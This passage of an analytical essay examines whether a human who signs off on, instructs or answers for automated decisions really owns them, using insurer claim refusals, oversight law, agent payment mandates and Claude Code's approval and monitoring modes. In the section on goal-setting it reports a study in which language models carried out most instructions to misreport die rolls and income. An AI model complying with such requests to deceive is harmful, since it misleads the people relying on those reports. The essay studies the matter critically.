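The patients also relied on a section of California's Health and Safety Code under which only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional may "deny or modify" a request on grounds of medical necessity. A rule that specifies only who may refuse care leaves room for Cigna's defence, because a doctor's name was on every refusal. A later California law, SB 1120, in force since January 2025, also requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Software may not itself refuse care on grounds of medical necessity.

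In September 2026 California also banned employers from letting AI alone decide whether to fire someone. Employers could evade such a ban in the way Wagner describes unless it also specifies what the human has to contribute.

Wagner quotes guidance on European data protection law from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU regulators, under which human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the available data. The UK has a similar test of "meaningful human involvement". Under the previous law, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already advised that reviewers should weigh a recommendation against other factors and not apply it routinely.

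Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered the UK test in a report of 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's conclusion that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must also be allowed, and able in practice, to act on that view in the time available. The government missed its deadline for responding to the report and has made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

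Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. As Crick summarises it, those people should be aware of the system's limitations and of automation bias, and should be able to disregard, override or stop its output where appropriate. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

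Article 14 is mainly about what a person *can* do. An insurer could train its doctors in the limits of its software, give them an override button, and still have them sign fifty refusals in ten seconds. California's law comes closer to the principle because it requires the clinician to look at the particular patient. But neither sets a minimum review time, and a doctor could open a file and close it without considering anything.

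### Twelve assumptions about oversight

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed. The table gives shortened versions with the EDPS's examples.

| Assumption | Example of its failure |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was built for | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
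| It will hand unusual cases to a person | A symptom checker used in the NHS missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists did worse when an AI gave them wrong suggestions |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham frequently followed software that predicted reoffending |
| The supervisor has the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change how England's exam regulator used its grading algorithm in 2020 |
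| People and machines work better together | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override a system they didn't understand |
| The supervisor has a workable way to override | Some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or banned changes to the software's profiles |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse antidepressant treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation |
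| Oversight makes up for a weak system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's cancer software |
| Supervisors know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country lacked training in a tool for assessing domestic violence |
| They are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television when it killed a pedestrian |
| Their intentions fit the role | Australian officials had targets for the number of welfare debt notices they issued |

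Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. The antidepressant finding comes from a controlled experiment with 220 clinicians, while the account of the Basque tool rests on reports that its users lacked training. The examples also don't all involve approving a result. A driver who must take the wheel has a different job from a doctor with a queue of claims, and the driver's main problem is a lack of warning.

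The fourth assumption comes closest to the version of the principle that requires only that a human make the final decision. The EDPS recommends treating a system as if it operated autonomously wherever people rely heavily on its recommendations. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the organisation, because it knows how its reviewers work, while a refused patient sees only a signed letter.

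### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

If the facts must be able to change a reviewer's decision, the conditions for a real sign-off follow from asking what she would need in order to stop a mistake. Suppose the software wants to refuse a claim that the insurer ought to pay. The reviewer will prevent this only if she has:

- **independent information**, meaning something besides the machine's conclusion that could show the conclusion is wrong;
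- the **competence** to see what that information means;
- enough **time** to look at it and think;
- the **authority** to change the result;
- **no penalty for refusing** that would lead her to approve it anyway.

If a reviewer lacks the information, competence, time or authority to stop a wrong refusal, it goes through. The last condition, that she won't be penalized for declining to sign, is slightly different because a brave reviewer might decline anyway. She would be making a decision, but an office can't rely on all its staff being that brave.

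Cigna's doctors were qualified to judge medical necessity, but according to ProPublica they didn't have the information to do so. Claims reached them because the codes didn't match, so the information they saw could only support a refusal. Two former Cigna doctors said it didn't even include the patient's gender.

Independent information can still come through a machine. Software may fetch the patient's file, as long as it doesn't show only the pages that support its recommendation. The EDPS suggests that reviewers might also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Doing so did not protect people from wrong recommendations in the heart-sound experiment, so it is probably more useful for checking for automation bias than for preventing it.

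Penalties for overriding a system can be informal, and reviewers may fear the consequences if the system later turns out to be right, according to the EDPS. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, put more direct pressure on staff. It uses an algorithm to predict how many days of care a patient needs, and its internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the prediction. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. An employee in that position may have a complete file but little real choice. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled, though ProPublica doesn't report that slower doctors faced consequences.

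The EDPS has its own list of conditions, drawn from research by Sterz and colleagues, which largely overlaps with this one but adds that the reviewer should have "fitting intentions", such as wanting the outcome to be fair. This condition matters in practice. In experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that the EDPS describes, 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. But the EDPS wants oversight to protect people from harm, whereas the principle tests only whether a human decided, so a prejudiced loan officer who reads every file and refuses the applicants she dislikes meets all five conditions.

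Even when the conditions are met and a reviewer is able to decide, she may still sign without looking. Airport security checks for this with software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, then tells screeners whether they caught or missed them. This is the same idea as planting errors in a loan officer's queue, and it shows that an organisation that takes its reviewers' job seriously can test them routinely.

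### Seventy-two seconds

Time is the easiest condition to measure. A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each (28,800 ÷ 400) if she takes no breaks. At 240 words a minute, reading about 290 words, roughly a one-page letter, would take all of that time and leave none for thinking about the case.

The average is a little misleading, because she doesn't have to spend the same time on every case. She could spend 20 seconds on each of 360 easy cases and nine minutes on each of the other 40. That might be a reasonable day's work if she could tell within 20 seconds which cases were easy. If she relies on the machine to sort the cases, it determines where she exercises judgement, and she will probably miss a mistaken claim that it marks as easy.

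Suppose each case took 20 minutes before the office bought the machine, so 400 cases a day kept 17 people busy. With 72-second sign-offs, the office needs one person. If the machine writes the letter but a real decision still takes 12 minutes because someone has to read the file and think, the office needs ten people. The machine then saves seven salaries instead of sixteen. Most of the saving in the original business case therefore came from people no longer reading the files, and reading them was a large part of what made the decisions their own.

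Cigna's figures suggest a similar conclusion. Muney said that reviewing each claim by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. The 300,000 refusals reportedly took about 100 hours, less than a third of one doctor's time over two months. Spending 72 seconds on each would have required about 19 full-time doctors over the same two months, and spending ten minutes on each would have required about 156.

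It is less obvious whether having a doctor review each refusal would have been worth the cost. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to its list. It estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $25 and leaves $110 of the saving. If the doctors then found that a quarter of the refusals were wrong, the saving would drop to about $76 per flagged claim. But former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, which involved a nurse and a doctor, cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that price Cigna would lose money on these refusals, which is why it had previously just paid many small claims.

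A real sign-off doesn't always remove the saving from automation, but it often removes much of it. A company that can't afford real reviews may have other options. Cigna could have gone back to paying for the nerve test, or told its customers that the plan covered it only for certain illnesses. With a disclosed rule, nobody would have had to pretend that a doctor had considered each patient, though customers might have chosen another plan.

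### Samples, refusals and appeals

A defender of automation can reply that nobody needs to review every case. Factories don't inspect every screw, and an office could give one reviewer 20 randomly chosen cases from each day's 400. She would have 24 minutes for each and could meet all five conditions.

Suppose the machine decides 400 cases a day and gets 2% of them wrong, and a reviewer reads 20 of the files each day. The machine makes eight mistakes a day, and she finds one every two or three days. After 20 working days, she has read 400 files and found about eight of the 160 mistakes. From her results, the managers can estimate that the true error rate is somewhere between 1% and 4%. If most of the mistakes she found involve the same kind of patient, the managers can correct the rule for everyone. A reviewer hurrying through all 8,000 cases might never have noticed the pattern.

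But the other 152 people with wrong results get nothing unless somebody goes back to look for them. The EDPS raises this objection and adds that sampling usually catches mistakes only after they have taken effect. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the machine's confidence is low, and covering different groups of people. These measures make sampling a better check on the machine, but they don't turn the unread cases into human decisions. The managers who study the sample own the decision to keep using the machine, while the machine makes the individual decisions under their authority.

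Reviewing exceptions works better if the office can identify them reliably. The machine may not detect an unusual case, but it can easily separate refusals from approvals. If 40 of the 400 cases are refusals, the reviewer can spend 12 minutes on each and let the approvals go through without review. Few patients would object to an approval that no doctor had reviewed. California's rule on medical necessity allows this because it restricts who may "deny or modify" a request, not who may grant one.

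This arrangement has limits too. When a council offers its only flat to one applicant, it refuses all the others, so it has no harmless approvals to automate. Wrongly approving a dangerous drug can be worse than wrongly refusing a safe one. The arrangement also helps only when refusals are rare enough for people to review properly. Cigna says it automatically pays most of the claims that go through PxDx, yet its doctors still had 300,000 refusals in two months.

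Cigna's former executives stressed that patients could appeal, which leaves patients to pick out the exceptions. Those who appeal do get a real decision. But according to one of its documents, Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal, and the others may be too ill, busy or discouraged to appeal even if the refusal was wrong. At that rate, a company that relied on appeals alone would leave about 95% of its refusals without a human decision and save money on the wrong ones.

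At final approval, a person who signs off a machine's result owns it only if she could have refused it and actually considered the case. To be able to refuse it, she needs independent information about that case, the competence and time to assess it, the authority to change the result, and no penalty for doing so. If an office has people review only samples or exceptions, they own the decisions they reviewed, and the office has merely authorised the rest.

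## Acting: instructions given in advance

When a machine acts on an earlier instruction, nobody considers or approves the particular case at that moment. If a person decided what happens, she did so when she gave the instruction. People have long accepted this from kitchen timers, but they are less used to it from software that writes to their friends. Blaker thinks users would be alarmed if LinkedIn began sending its ready-written messages automatically, though he expects that in twenty years they will find it normal.

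### Three instructions about friends

Suppose a man has an agent that can send messages, buy things and answer invitations for him. The table shows three instructions he could give it.

| Instruction | What he settled | What the agent still decides | Could he foresee the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send Ann this text on 3 June" | Recipient, words and date | Nothing that matters | Yes, word for word |
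| "Greet my friends on their birthdays" | That friends get a greeting, and when | Who counts as a friend, and what to write | The occasion, but not the words or every recipient |
| "Keep my friendships in good repair" | An aim | What good repair means, whom to contact, when and how | Hardly at all |

He gives the first instruction on 20 May, when he hears that Ann has a job interview on 3 June. He types "Good luck today!" and tells the agent to send it on the morning of the interview. On Bratman's account of plans, he made the decision on 20 May and the agent only carries it out. If the employer cancels the interview and he forgets about the text, Ann will get a puzzling message, but it will still be his, just as a letter is still its writer's after he posts it.

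With the birthday instruction, he has decided that Ann will hear from him on her birthday. He has authorised the agent to decide the rest, including whether the greeting jokes about her age and whether his former landlord gets one too.

Someone who gives the last instruction decides very little, since almost everybody wants their friendships in good repair. To carry it out, the agent might accept an invitation from Ann, apologise to a cousin, or lend someone money. If two of his friends quarrel, the agent may have to take a side. He could have foreseen that it would do something for his friends, but not any of these particular things.

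### Greene's remark and the regress

Joshua Greene remarked to Conn that humans in some sense delegate every decision an AI system makes. This is harder to answer when machines also delegate. Suppose the man's agent delegates the choice of a present for Ann to a second program, which delegates the choice of shop to a third. He has never heard of the third program, but he authorised the agent that started the chain. If he had given no instruction, the chain would lead back to whoever built the agent and switched it on.

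A human has therefore authorised every machine decision, at least indirectly. If indirect authorisation is enough to own a decision, the principle rules out no automation. Cigna's batches of refusals would pass the test regardless of what the doctors did, because its managers had authorised the software.

In *AI as Mediator*, the machine learning researcher Williamson (2021) traces automated decisions back to earlier human ones. He imagines adopting a rule that he will take an umbrella whenever the forecast gives more than a 30% chance of rain, then checking his phone each morning and doing what the rule requires. He argues that the phone hasn't taken over his decision, because he decided when he adopted the rule, and that he is responsible if he gets wet. He thinks the same holds for more serious uses of AI, where someone commissioned the technology and should answer for it. He also points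 out that an explicit rule, unlike a hunch each morning, has a record that people can evaluate.

The umbrella example suits his purpose because the rule settles everything he cares about, and the forecast only supplies a fact. A 30% threshold makes sense for someone who minds a soaking about three times as much as carrying an umbrella all day (if a soaking rates 10 for badness and carrying the umbrella rates 3, the two options break even at 3 ÷ 10). If he instead told his phone to have "whatever I need today" delivered, the phone would have to judge what he needs. He would still have commissioned the result, and he may be the right person to answer for it. But he commissioned the result in both cases, so tracing it back to him can't show which case leaves the decision with a human.

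The opposite view is that a human must make every decision herself. If she has to do so at the moment of action, even an oven timer is unacceptable, because she may be out for a walk when it switches the oven off. A defender can reply that she made the decision when she set the timer. A thermostat is a slightly harder case, because she chooses the temperature but doesn't know when the weather will cause the heating to turn on. Rejecting thermostats would be absurd, so making a decision has to include adopting a rule that a machine later applies to facts she doesn't yet know.

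It is harder to say where this stops. Greene asked about flexible machines, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?"

### Specificity, foreseeability and the chance to revoke

To judge whether a person owns what a machine does, it is more useful to ask whether her instruction left value-laden choices open than to count the open choices. One answer is that she owns the result only if her instruction was specific. This ranks the man's three instructions correctly, but every instruction leaves something open, and most of the gaps don't matter. Conn's article contrasts letting Google Maps choose a route with letting a car choose the destination. A driver who asks for the way to her sister's house leaves dozens of turns open and probably doesn't care about any of them, but if she lets the car choose a restaurant, she may have wanted to make that one choice herself.

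A person can also give a fully specific instruction without understanding it. For example, someone who copies a 200-line script from a web forum to tidy her computer, but can't read it, has specified every deletion without deciding which files to delete.

Perhaps she must be able to foresee what the machine will do. Whether she can depends on how one describes the act. The man could foresee that his agent would do something kind for Ann, but not that it would send lilies, which remind her of her father's funeral. Samuel knew that his checkers program would play to win, but he couldn't predict its moves. No one foresees an act in every detail, and almost any act is foreseeable if the description is vague enough. The relevant details are those that would have made the person say no.

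A person can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular case in which someone is harmed. Suppose the agent sends 40 birthday greetings a year and each has a 1% chance of hurting someone. The chance that at least one hurts someone in a year is about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If the man knows this, he has decided to take the risk, but not to hurt Ann.

A person can foresee an act without deciding on it. A mother who leaves her son in charge of dinner may know that he will order pizza, but he still chooses it. With a machine, foreseeing is closer to deciding. Someone who knows exactly what a machine will do, and switches it on for that purpose, has in effect chosen the result.

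A person who can revoke an instruction doesn't necessarily make the decisions that follow from it. The head of a company can overrule any employee without making every employee's decisions. A veto also has little value unless the person learns about the act in time to use it. Each evening, the man's agent could list the messages it plans to send the next morning unless he objects. If he reads the list carefully, his silence is close to real approval. But if it has thirty entries and he is tired, he may not read it, and the agent will still treat his silence as consent.

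A person can own a decision that he can't revoke, such as posting a letter. Revocability matters most for instructions that keep running. A calendar reminder to send a friend a greeting gives him a chance to reconsider if they have fallen out. If an agent sends the greeting itself, he needs some other way to find out about it and change the instruction.

### Contracts, payments and weapons

Contract law requires very little human involvement. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, covers contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each action. Massachusetts's version of the rule, *Section 14*, allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached.

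Suppose a factory's software orders bearings whenever stock falls below 2,000, and a supplier's software accepts the order overnight. The factory can't escape the contract just because no one was awake to approve it. The Act's drafters treated the software as a tool and found the necessary intention in how people program and use it. They also foresaw that programs might learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the Act's definition of such software.

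This comes close to treating authorisation as enough, but the reason is that the supplier needs to be able to rely on the order, which has little to do with who decided. Section 14 also doesn't make every automated order binding regardless of its terms. If a faulty sensor led the software to order 100,000 bearings, the ordinary law of mistake would still apply.

Payment companies want better evidence of what a customer authorised. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for authentication standards, said it would develop standards for purchases by AI agents, drawing on AP2 and a similar contribution from Mastercard. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase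 would go roughly as follows.

1. The user describes what she wants. A shopping agent, which normally runs on a language model, drafts two *open mandates*. One limits what it may buy, and the other limits what it may pay and by which method.
2. The agent repeats the task back to her. She reads the limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved, and approves them, for instance with her fingerprint.
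3. The signed mandates contain the agent's cryptographic key, so that other agents can't use them. AP2's designers recommend making them expire as soon as the task allows.
4. The agent then works without further human interaction under AP2. When the price falls to $94, the shop sends it a signed checkout for the shoes.
5. The agent signs *closed mandates* for this exact purchase with its own key.
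6. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the purchase against her limits on payment. The shop checks it against her limits on what the agent may buy. Both have to run these checks in ordinary code, even if they use language models elsewhere.
7. The payment goes through and the parties receive receipts. In a dispute, they can use the mandates and receipts as evidence of what each of them saw.

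In another AP2 mode, the user is present at the end, sees the final checkout and approves it herself, so the agent never signs for her.

The advance mandate works very well for the shoes. The user chose the pair and the highest price she would pay, so the agent only has to notice when the price falls. An outsider can verify what she authorised much better from the mandate than from a log of clicks. If a shop isn't sure it can meet her request, it can also require her to come back and confirm it.

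The documentation's other example is harder. A user asks for two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. Ordinary code can check the price, but it can check "close to the main stage" only if someone has turned the phrase into, say, a list of seating blocks. The shopping agent drafts the limits, so it may choose the blocks, and the user may approve them without looking at a seating plan. That would put her in much the same position as an official who approves a machine's list of themes.

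Even a careful list leaves the agent some discretion. Suppose it pays $990 for two seats when seats one row further back cost $300. Both purchases are within the limits, so every check would succeed, but many users would be furious. One of AP2's guiding principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". The checks can verify that a purchase falls within the limits the user signed, but the agent inferred those limits from her request and then chose between the seats. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as settling who may do what, on whose behalf and under what constraints. AP2 handles these matters of authorisation well, but it doesn't establish that the user chose the $990 seats over the $300 ones.

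US weapons policy is worded much more loosely, even though the decision is much graver. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. For example, a ship's crew may switch on a system that shoots down incoming missiles without case-by-case approval, because a person would often be too slow to give it.

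The directive also requires weapons to stay within limits of time and area that are consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so should break off or seek further input. These limits work somewhat like the ones in a payment mandate. A commander who activates a missile defence for an hour, over open sea with no civilian aircraft nearby, has made most of the important decisions in advance. If she sends a weapon into a town for a week to attack "enemy fighters", the weapon has to determine who is a fighter and how much danger to bystanders is acceptable. The right level of judgement varies, so a flexible word like "appropriate" is useful, but whether the second deployment meets that standard depends on who interprets the word.

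### Cheating by setting a goal

So far, a broader instruction has meant that the person decides less, but it can also change what she is willing to decide. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a die-roll task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for every point they reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

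In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report them. Köbis and colleagues counted how many were fully honest.

| How participants reported | What they had to choose | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | A number for each roll | About 95% |
| By rules | What the program should report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
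| By training data | One of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| By goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study with 801 people let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues had expected people to cheat more when they didn't have to spell out how. To cheat by rules, a participant had to enter something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". With the dial, she could just ask for profit. They suggest that a vague instruction makes people feel less bad about cheating because they can avoid telling the machine to lie. This is plausible, but their questions about participants' feelings gave unclear results. It also doesn't explain a result the researchers hadn't anticipated, that honesty was already 20 percentage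 points lower with explicit rules than when people reported for themselves.

The 15% figure depends on a strict definition of honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings, "maximize accuracy", counted as honest. Someone who chose the next setting, perhaps thinking that a little attention to profit was harmless, counted as a partial cheat. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues measured the reported totals instead, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit". The stakes were tiny, and cheating could hurt only whoever paid for the experiment, so the exact percentages may not apply to a company's accounts.

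The dial is a clear case of deciding by goal. Each setting gave the program a target total between 35 and 60, and the program changed rolls at random until they added up to it. A participant who chose a middle setting therefore decided roughly how much the program would lie, but not which rolls it would lie about. She made the value-laden choice, between accuracy and money, and it made no difference to anyone which rolls were changed, so it seems wrong to say that she only authorised the lying.

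So the people who set goals in this experiment owned more of the decision than they might have liked to admit. The man who wants to maintain his friendships differs because his goal leaves the value-laden choices open. A sales manager who tells an agent to "maximize revenue" may be somewhere in between. If she knows that misleading customers is the easiest way to do it, she is much like the participants who turned the dial to profit. If that never occurred to her, she hasn't decided to mislead anyone, though she may have been careless.

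In a later study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language and could be as vague as they liked. They reported that only about 25% of their instructions asked for any cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules. So vagueness alone probably doesn't make people dishonest. A dial that offers "maximize profit" as a ready-made option may make people think the designers expect cheating.

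Köbis and colleagues also compared human agents with language models. Across the die-roll task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, obeyed about 60% to 95%. Newer models have since replaced these, so current rates may differ. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instruction, reduced compliance the most.

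Greene worries about the limits that people leave unstated when they give instructions. A human assistant rarely needs to hear these limits, because the assistant also decides whether to act and may refuse. Someone who gives the same instruction to a machine that won't refuse authorises more actions without making any more decisions. Designers can add prohibitions, but they are then making those decisions for the user.

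### Where software developers want AI to stop

Programmers have more experience than most people of giving instructions to agents. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI in their work over the next one to three years. The researchers sorted 1,535 answers about particular tasks by the most autonomy the developer would accept. In 74% of the answers, the developer wanted at least to approve the AI's work before it took effect. In another 10%, the AI could go ahead unless the developer stopped it, and in 16% it could act with little or no human involvement.

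Developers accepted more autonomy for testing and security checks than for writing code. For design, planning, mentoring and communication, they typically wanted suggestions at most. One developer said a mistake in planning could "derail entire projects". These four kinds of work also involve the most value judgments, so the developers' preferences fit the principle fairly well.

Choudhuri and colleagues also examined which factors were associated with developers' willingness to give up the required approval. Developers who identified more strongly with a task were less willing to give it up (an odds ratio of 0.78 for each standard deviation). Like Kuflik's crossword solver, they may want to do the task themselves. Those who found a task more demanding were more willing (1.20), which is a little worrying because a demanding task may require the most judgment from the machine. Developers who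 felt more accountable were less willing to let AI produce the work at all, even subject to their approval (0.82). These are modest associations from one company, and developers with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

People's recorded behavior differs from these wishes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before it changes files or runs commands, or the user can approve all such actions in advance. Anthropic's "Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice" (2026) reports that new users approved everything in advance in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

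Anthropic, which sells the product, interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The rise in interruptions supports that interpretation, because people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. But some of the difference may arise because people who keep using the tool differ from those who quit, and an interruption doesn't show that the user understood what the agent had been doing. A user can stop only what she notices, and some actions, such as deleting a database, may finish before she notices them.

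Approving each step can be a poor safeguard too. In a March 2026 post about a new "auto mode", Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Someone who answers yes that often may stop reading the requests. But in a session with 50 requests, the other 7% would amount to three or four refusals, and a user who approves everything in advance has to catch those problems some other way.

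In auto mode, a separate model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it considers too risky. This may well be safer than approving everything, and it spares the user dozens of interruptions. It also lets a machine choose which actions a human needs to consider. Blaker predicted that people would keep moving the "real decision" one step further, from remembering to writing and then to sending. Here the human's remaining decision would be whether to use the mode, which is close to the point where Greene's regress ends. How much that matters depends on what the agent is doing. A developer may not care how the agent names the variables in a program she has specified, but she probably cares which customer records it may delete.

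On the defensible version of the principle, a person owns what a machine does on an earlier instruction only if that instruction, as she understood it, settled the value-laden choices in the act. If she left such a choice open, she authorised what the machine chose but does not own it, even if the machine stayed within every limit she set. She can leave the machine to check facts and fill in details that she would have no reason to care about. If the instruction stays in force, she must also be able to find out what the machine is doing and stop it when her reasons change.

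## Answering for a decision one did not make

If a person authorises a machine to act and leaves value-laden choices open, somebody may still have to answer for what it does. A defender of the principle could say that a human owns a decision as long as she must justify it when asked. This version is attractive in practice because an organisation can name someone in advance to answer for every decision, however fast the machine works, and an outsider can easily check that it has done so.

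### The man who is happy to take the blame

Blaker's counterexample to this version was a man who makes no decisions but is happy to take the blame. It isn't obvious what is wrong with his offer. We can't object just that he didn't make the decisions, because this version doesn't require him to. People also often answer for decisions that others made. Few would call it a trick if a minister apologised in parliament for a deportation order that an official she had never met signed by mistake.

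The minister can ask the official why he signed the order, tell parliament what she learns, and change the guidance so that it doesn't happen again. The blame-taker can do none of this. If a rejected applicant asks him for a reason, he can only repeat that it is his fault, which does nothing to help the next applicant.

He also seems to think that he can choose what to be blamed for. People usually blame someone for doing something wrong, and he did wrong by letting a machine decide without looking. He deserves blame for that whether or not he is willing to accept it.

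### One refusal and six senses of "responsible"

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings. Kuflik distinguished six, listed in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. An example makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose a council gives disabled parking permits to people who can't walk 100 metres. A man's doctor writes that he can walk 80. The council's software reads this as 800 and drafts a refusal, and an official with a long queue signs it.

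| Sense | Roughly what it means | In the case of the permit |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Having helped to bring something about | The software's misreading and the official's signature both led to the refusal |
| Functional role | Having a job to do in a system, as a pump does | The software reads letters and drafts replies |
| Role | Having the duties of a position | The official has to check refusals before she signs them |
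| Moral accountability | Being someone whom others can fairly ask for a justification | The man can ask the official, but not the software |
| Honorific | Being conscientious | An official who signs without looking isn't acting responsibly |
| Oversight | Having to review whether a delegate still does its job, and to replace it if not | The head of department has to find out whether the software misreads letters |

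Liability comes from an earlier classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, not from Kuflik's list. It concerns who has to pay compensation or face punishment. Under a rule of strict liability, the council might have to compensate the man even if nobody there had done anything wrong.

The official is one cause of the refusal, and she neglected a duty to check it. She is accountable, but mainly for signing without looking. If the man asks why the council thinks he can walk 800 metres, she can't tell him, because she didn't know it thought so. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that people who use AI need to understand it partly because they owe reasons to those it affects. By this standard, the official owes the man an explanation of the refusal.

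Kuflik was most concerned with oversight. He thought people could reasonably defer to a computer that was better than they were at a task, much as patients defer to doctors, but only if they reviewed from time to time whether it was working as they had authorised and were ready to withdraw its authority. Such reviews protect future applicants better than this one. A head of department who examines the software every three months may prevent the next hundred wrong refusals, but the review comes after the man's letter has gone out.

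### Machines that nobody can predict

In the permit case, the official could have caught the mistake by opening the file. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) suggests that with machines that learn, there might be nobody who could do the same. He starts from the premise that people can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.

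With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the user by specifying what the machine will do. The user can then predict its behavior and is responsible for how she uses it. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias applies this even to candles. Someone who burns down her house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

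His second premise is that a learning machine upsets this arrangement by changing its own rules after it has left the factory. His examples include lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower. If one of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually reach the shortest possible total waiting time. But it couldn't have predicted or prevented this wait, which resulted from what the lift had learned in the building. The wait isn't necessarily a defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. If the machine uses a neural network, nobody can directly read what it has learned.

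Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of these machines' actions to be justly held responsible for them. He thinks society is unlikely to give the machines up and therefore faces a *responsibility gap*.

The argument is strongest for particular outcomes. The manufacturer couldn't foresee this wait, but it could foresee that some people would have long waits. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. Likewise, whoever installed them took a risk and can explain why it seemed worth taking. But nobody can give a reason for keeping this executive on the 34th floor. That hardly matters with a lift, because nobody owes him a reason, but a council does owe an applicant a reason for refusing him in particular.

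Matthias also considered having a human expert check every result and take responsibility for it. He was writing about a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and he dismissed the idea because if an expert were available, nobody would need the machine. His objection is too hasty, since a machine can do much of the work and still leave a person a real decision. But a proper check uses up much of the saving, as the arithmetic of sign-offs showed, which may be why so many organisations settle for a nominal check.

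In many accidents, several people clearly did something wrong, but it is hard to say how much each should answer for. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The current version of *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and a failure to follow up on accident reports. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them irrelevant to safety, that she tended to ignore them. Without the other failures, her inattention might not have harmed anyone.

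### Blaming the nearest human

When many people have contributed to an accident, the one at the controls is the easiest to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one’s job?* explains that this can happen even if the operator had limited control.

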